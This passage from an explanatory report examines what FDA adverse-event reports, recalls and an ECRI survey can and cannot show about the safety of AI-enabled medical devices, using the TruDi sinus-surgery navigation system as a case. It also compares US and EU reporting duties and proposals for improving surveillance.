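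The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. It publishes them in a database called MAUDE, whose contents are moving to a new system in 2026. Manufacturers of some devices may group several malfunctions into one summary report, so a single entry can cover several events. Of the 903 AI devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 552 were eligible for summary reporting.

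### Why can't the reports give a rate?

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)* warns that MAUDE reports alone can't establish how common an event is or what caused it. People report only some events, the reports contain mistakes, nobody has verified that the device was responsible, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

The number of reports, R, depends on three quantities:

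R = N × p × r

Here N is the number of uses, p is the chance of an event in each use, and r is the share of events that somebody reports. Suppose a database receives 20 reports a year about a device, and people report 10% of events, so 200 events occur each year. The same 20 reports could mean a risk of 1 in 1,000 per use if hospitals used the device 200,000 times that year, or 1 in 100 if they used it 20,000 times.

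The share of events that people report can also change when the risk does not. A lawsuit, a news story or a simpler reporting form may prompt people to report events they would have ignored before.

### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compares FDA reports on the device from before and after this change.

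TruDi was the subject of eight reports in its roughly three years on the market without AI, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since AI was added, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. They describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened because the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and both have sued.

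Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the TruDi system or its AI and any alleged injury. It said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits.

If the 100 reports cover about four years, the annual number rose from 2.7 to 25, a factor of about 9.4. The rise is far too large to be chance, but it could come from any of the three quantities in the formula. The changes in the first two columns below are invented.

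| Operations per year | Share of events reported | Implied risk per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 9.4 times as high |
| 3 times as many | Unchanged | 3.1 times as high |
| 3 times as many | 3 times as high | About the same |
| 5 times as many | 3 times as high | 37% lower |

The injury reports are less sensitive to minor complaints, but there are few of them. If surgeons had used TruDi equally often each year and the risk had stayed the same, the chance that at most one of the 11 injuries fell in the first three years would be about 2%. If annual use had doubled after the change, that chance would be about 15%, which would make the rise in injuries much less striking.

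The AI's role in these operations is also unclear. Acclarent said it identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concern the position of the instruments, which might depend on a different part of the system. However, one lawsuit describes the AI as confirming that position.

To conclude that AI raised the risk, an investigator would need to know:

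1. How many operations used TruDi each year, with and without the AI software.
2. Whether the AI was active in each reported operation, and which version it was.
3. Whether hospitals or the manufacturer had become more likely to report events.
4. What the screen showed at the time of the injury, and where the instrument really was.
5. What else had changed, such as the hardware, the difficulty of the operations or the surgeons' experience.
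6. How often the same injuries happen with other navigation systems, or without one.

The best comparison would be between similar operations in the same years, with and without the AI software. The two strokes can't provide this, and because the same surgeon performed both operations, we can't separate the device's effect from that of the surgeon or the patients from them alone.

The lawsuits may reveal some of the missing evidence, because courts can order companies to produce internal documents. Tangermann reports in *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* that one suit alleges Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Even if this is true, its importance depends on what the 80% measured and whether surgeons relied on it. Lawsuit evidence can also remain secret. For example, Reuters could not review the surgeon's records because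 a court order protects them.

There are many reports, and most of the injury reports describe the same kind of error, so the reports justify an investigation, though they can't replace one.

### What do recalls add?

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an incident report, because the manufacturer has acknowledged a problem that needs correcting. In the US, recalls include repairs and software corrections as well as removals from the market.

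Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). They counted a recall once for each device it covered, so there were fewer than 182 separate problems. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions for 44. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

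Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the same FDA route, known as 510(k). That route doesn't require prospective tests on people. The 43% figure measures how soon recalls happen, so it doesn't support Reuters' description of it as about twice the recall rate of similar devices.

Part of the difference may arise because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared last year can only have had an early recall. But recalls still seem to be concentrated early after allowing for the age of the devices. Lee and colleagues also calculated the share of devices without a recall, using a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up. It was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The yearly risk of a first recall therefore fell from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% in the next two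 and 0.9% in the two after that.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6–4.7). This could mean that testing catches faults before launch, but devices with and without validation may also differ in other ways. Ren and colleagues similarly found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap was much smaller after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical device with no safety reports, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlapped widely.

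One of those characteristics was whether the product included hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Some recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may help explain why they found a stronger link with validation.

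Ren and colleagues also searched for reports in MAUDE and for safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers must issue these notices in Europe when they correct a device.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled in the US |
|---|---|---|
| US reports and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| US reports only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

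Devices that appeared in both sources were far more likely to have been recalled, so combining the sources helps. But the study counted all reports up to August 2024, and some may have come after a recall and so given no warning of it. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some matches. Manufacturers may also have found some faults themselves before anyone reported an event.

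Among the 43 recalled devices, the most common problem was how people used them, which affected 12 devices, compared with 11 for software operation and 10 for wrong or unexpected output. This is a reason to investigate the workflow as well as the algorithm. For nine of the recalled devices, at least one report or notice had too little information to classify the problem.

Recalls also miss faults that a supplier corrects in an ordinary update. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that were not labelled as recalls. A supplier that fixes a dangerous error without announcing it may therefore have fewer recalls on record than one that announces the fix.

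### What does "unsure" mean?

In August 2026, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

The true share of respondents who had encountered an error would be 31% if none of the unsure respondents had, and 66% if all of them had. The survey can't narrow this range. Leaving out the unsure answers would give 48%, but that assumes the unsure respondents encountered errors as often as the others, and they may work in hospitals with weaker monitoring. Some respondents who answered "no" may also have missed an error.

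A hospital would expect its safety leaders to know whether an AI tool has produced a wrong output. If they can't tell, the hospital probably has no reliable way to notice and record such outputs, so a lack of reports from that hospital would be weak evidence of safety. But "unsure" doesn't mean that an error happened, and some respondents may not work closely with the tools.

The 9% also isn't an error rate, because it counts respondents (about 11) rather than errors. A hospital with one harmful error in a million notes would count the same as a hospital with a thousand. With so few respondents and no information on how ECRI recruited them, the survey is also a weak guide to US hospitals in general.

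ECRI has run a confidential reporting network for medical technology since 1972 and has added a specific route for AI errors, including those caught in time. Its clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and issue public warnings about serious hazards. These investigations could reveal more about causes than an unverified database entry, but the network still depends on somebody noticing the error, and it doesn't count how often AI is used.

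### Which tools fall outside device rules?

Note-writing tools were the AI that ECRI's respondents encountered most often (37%), followed by decision support built into the record system and chatbots for clinicians (31% each). Many note-writing tools are outside the FDA's authority. Some decision support for clinicians is too, provided that the software doesn't analyse images or signals and lets the clinician independently check the basis for its advice.

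The anticoagulant error would probably fall into this gap. The software's summary led a doctor to prescribe the drug, but the software itself recommended nothing, so its supplier would have no duty to report the bleed to the FDA as a device event. The FDA's database could therefore hold very few reports about note-writing tools even if those tools were causing serious harm.

Other agencies cover parts of the gap. Joyce and colleagues describe a system divided among the FDA, a civil rights office and the federal office for health technology, alongside a growing number of state laws. They also want clearer rules for tools that hospitals build themselves.

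The European Union's AI Act has a similar boundary. It treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that software meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience doesn't perform a safety function. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers health. A supplier and a regulator could disagree about whether a tool that drafts medication lists is a safety component.

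### Which duties apply now?

US requirements to report device events are in force. Under Section 522 of the main US law on drugs and devices, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already in use. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* notes that the agency considers this power limited and lacks the resources to expand this surveillance much. As a result, the reports don't routinely come with a count of how often the device was used.

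The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, such as hospitals. Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. These logs could show which medication list an AI had read, but if a patient bled seven months after discharge, the hospital might already have deleted the logs.

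The July amendment postponed these deployer duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. For a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage, they start on 2 December 2027. The official reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated that month.

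*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. The amendment doesn't postpone this article, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

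Even then, Article 73 will add little reporting of physical injuries from medical devices. It requires reports about these devices only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, because EU device law already requires manufacturers to report serious injuries.

| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US: report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | In force |
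| US: collect data on a device in use | Manufacturers that receive an FDA order | In force |
| EU device law: report serious incidents and issue safety notices | Manufacturers | In force |
| EU AI Act: monitor use and keep logs | Deployers of high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk AI | Formally in force, probably little effect before the same dates |

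Many existing products will be exempt from the new duties for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer can also keep selling new units of the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

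### How could reporting improve?

Joyce and colleagues would start with reports made inside the hospital. They describe a system at Duke Health, in North Carolina, that adds an AI flag to the ordinary safety report. When somebody ticks it, a clinician with AI expertise and a monitor from the AI governance team join the review. Dashboards show adjusted event counts for each tool so that staff can compare tools and sites. A searchable inventory lists the AI tools the hospital uses and who is responsible for each.

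This fits easily into existing work and covers note-writing tools as well as devices. However, it relies on the person reporting to suspect AI, and the family doctor in the invented case would not have ticked the box. A hospital could reduce this problem by having its software fill in the flag automatically whenever an AI tool had contributed to the patient's record.

Paragon's proposal focuses on devices that can give different outputs for the same input and could cause at least moderate harm. Some would be retested periodically with the tests that the manufacturer used for FDA review, and less often if the results stayed stable. For devices whose design makes their output variable, record systems would collect errors and poor outcomes, and hospitals would add the totals to a shared registry. If the registry also counted uses, it would supply the missing denominator for calculating rates.

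Targeting keeps the cost down, but unpredictability is a questionable criterion for choosing targets, because a program that copies an outdated medication list every time is predictable and still dangerous. Repeating the original tests would also miss a failure caused by new patients or a new workflow, since the test cases would be unchanged. A scheme limited to medical devices would leave out most note-writing tools.

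The two proposals also differ on what fear of lawsuits does. Paragon expects it to encourage manufacturers and hospitals to join, because they would want to find faults before patients are injured. Joyce and colleagues worry that it discourages reporting, and suggest legal protection for those who share safety information. Both effects are plausible, since a company may want to know about a fault without leaving a record that it knew. But broad protection could make it harder for injured patients, such as the two in the TruDi lawsuits, to obtain evidence.

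A hospital can check how much any reporting system misses by comparing its reports with an audit. In the invented audit, doctors had signed 15 summaries that wrongly listed an anticoagulant as current. If staff had reported only one of these, the reporting share r would be about 7%, with an interval from 0.2% to 32%. This estimate is too imprecise to convert a count of reports into an error rate, but it would give the hospital reason not to treat a low count as evidence of safety.
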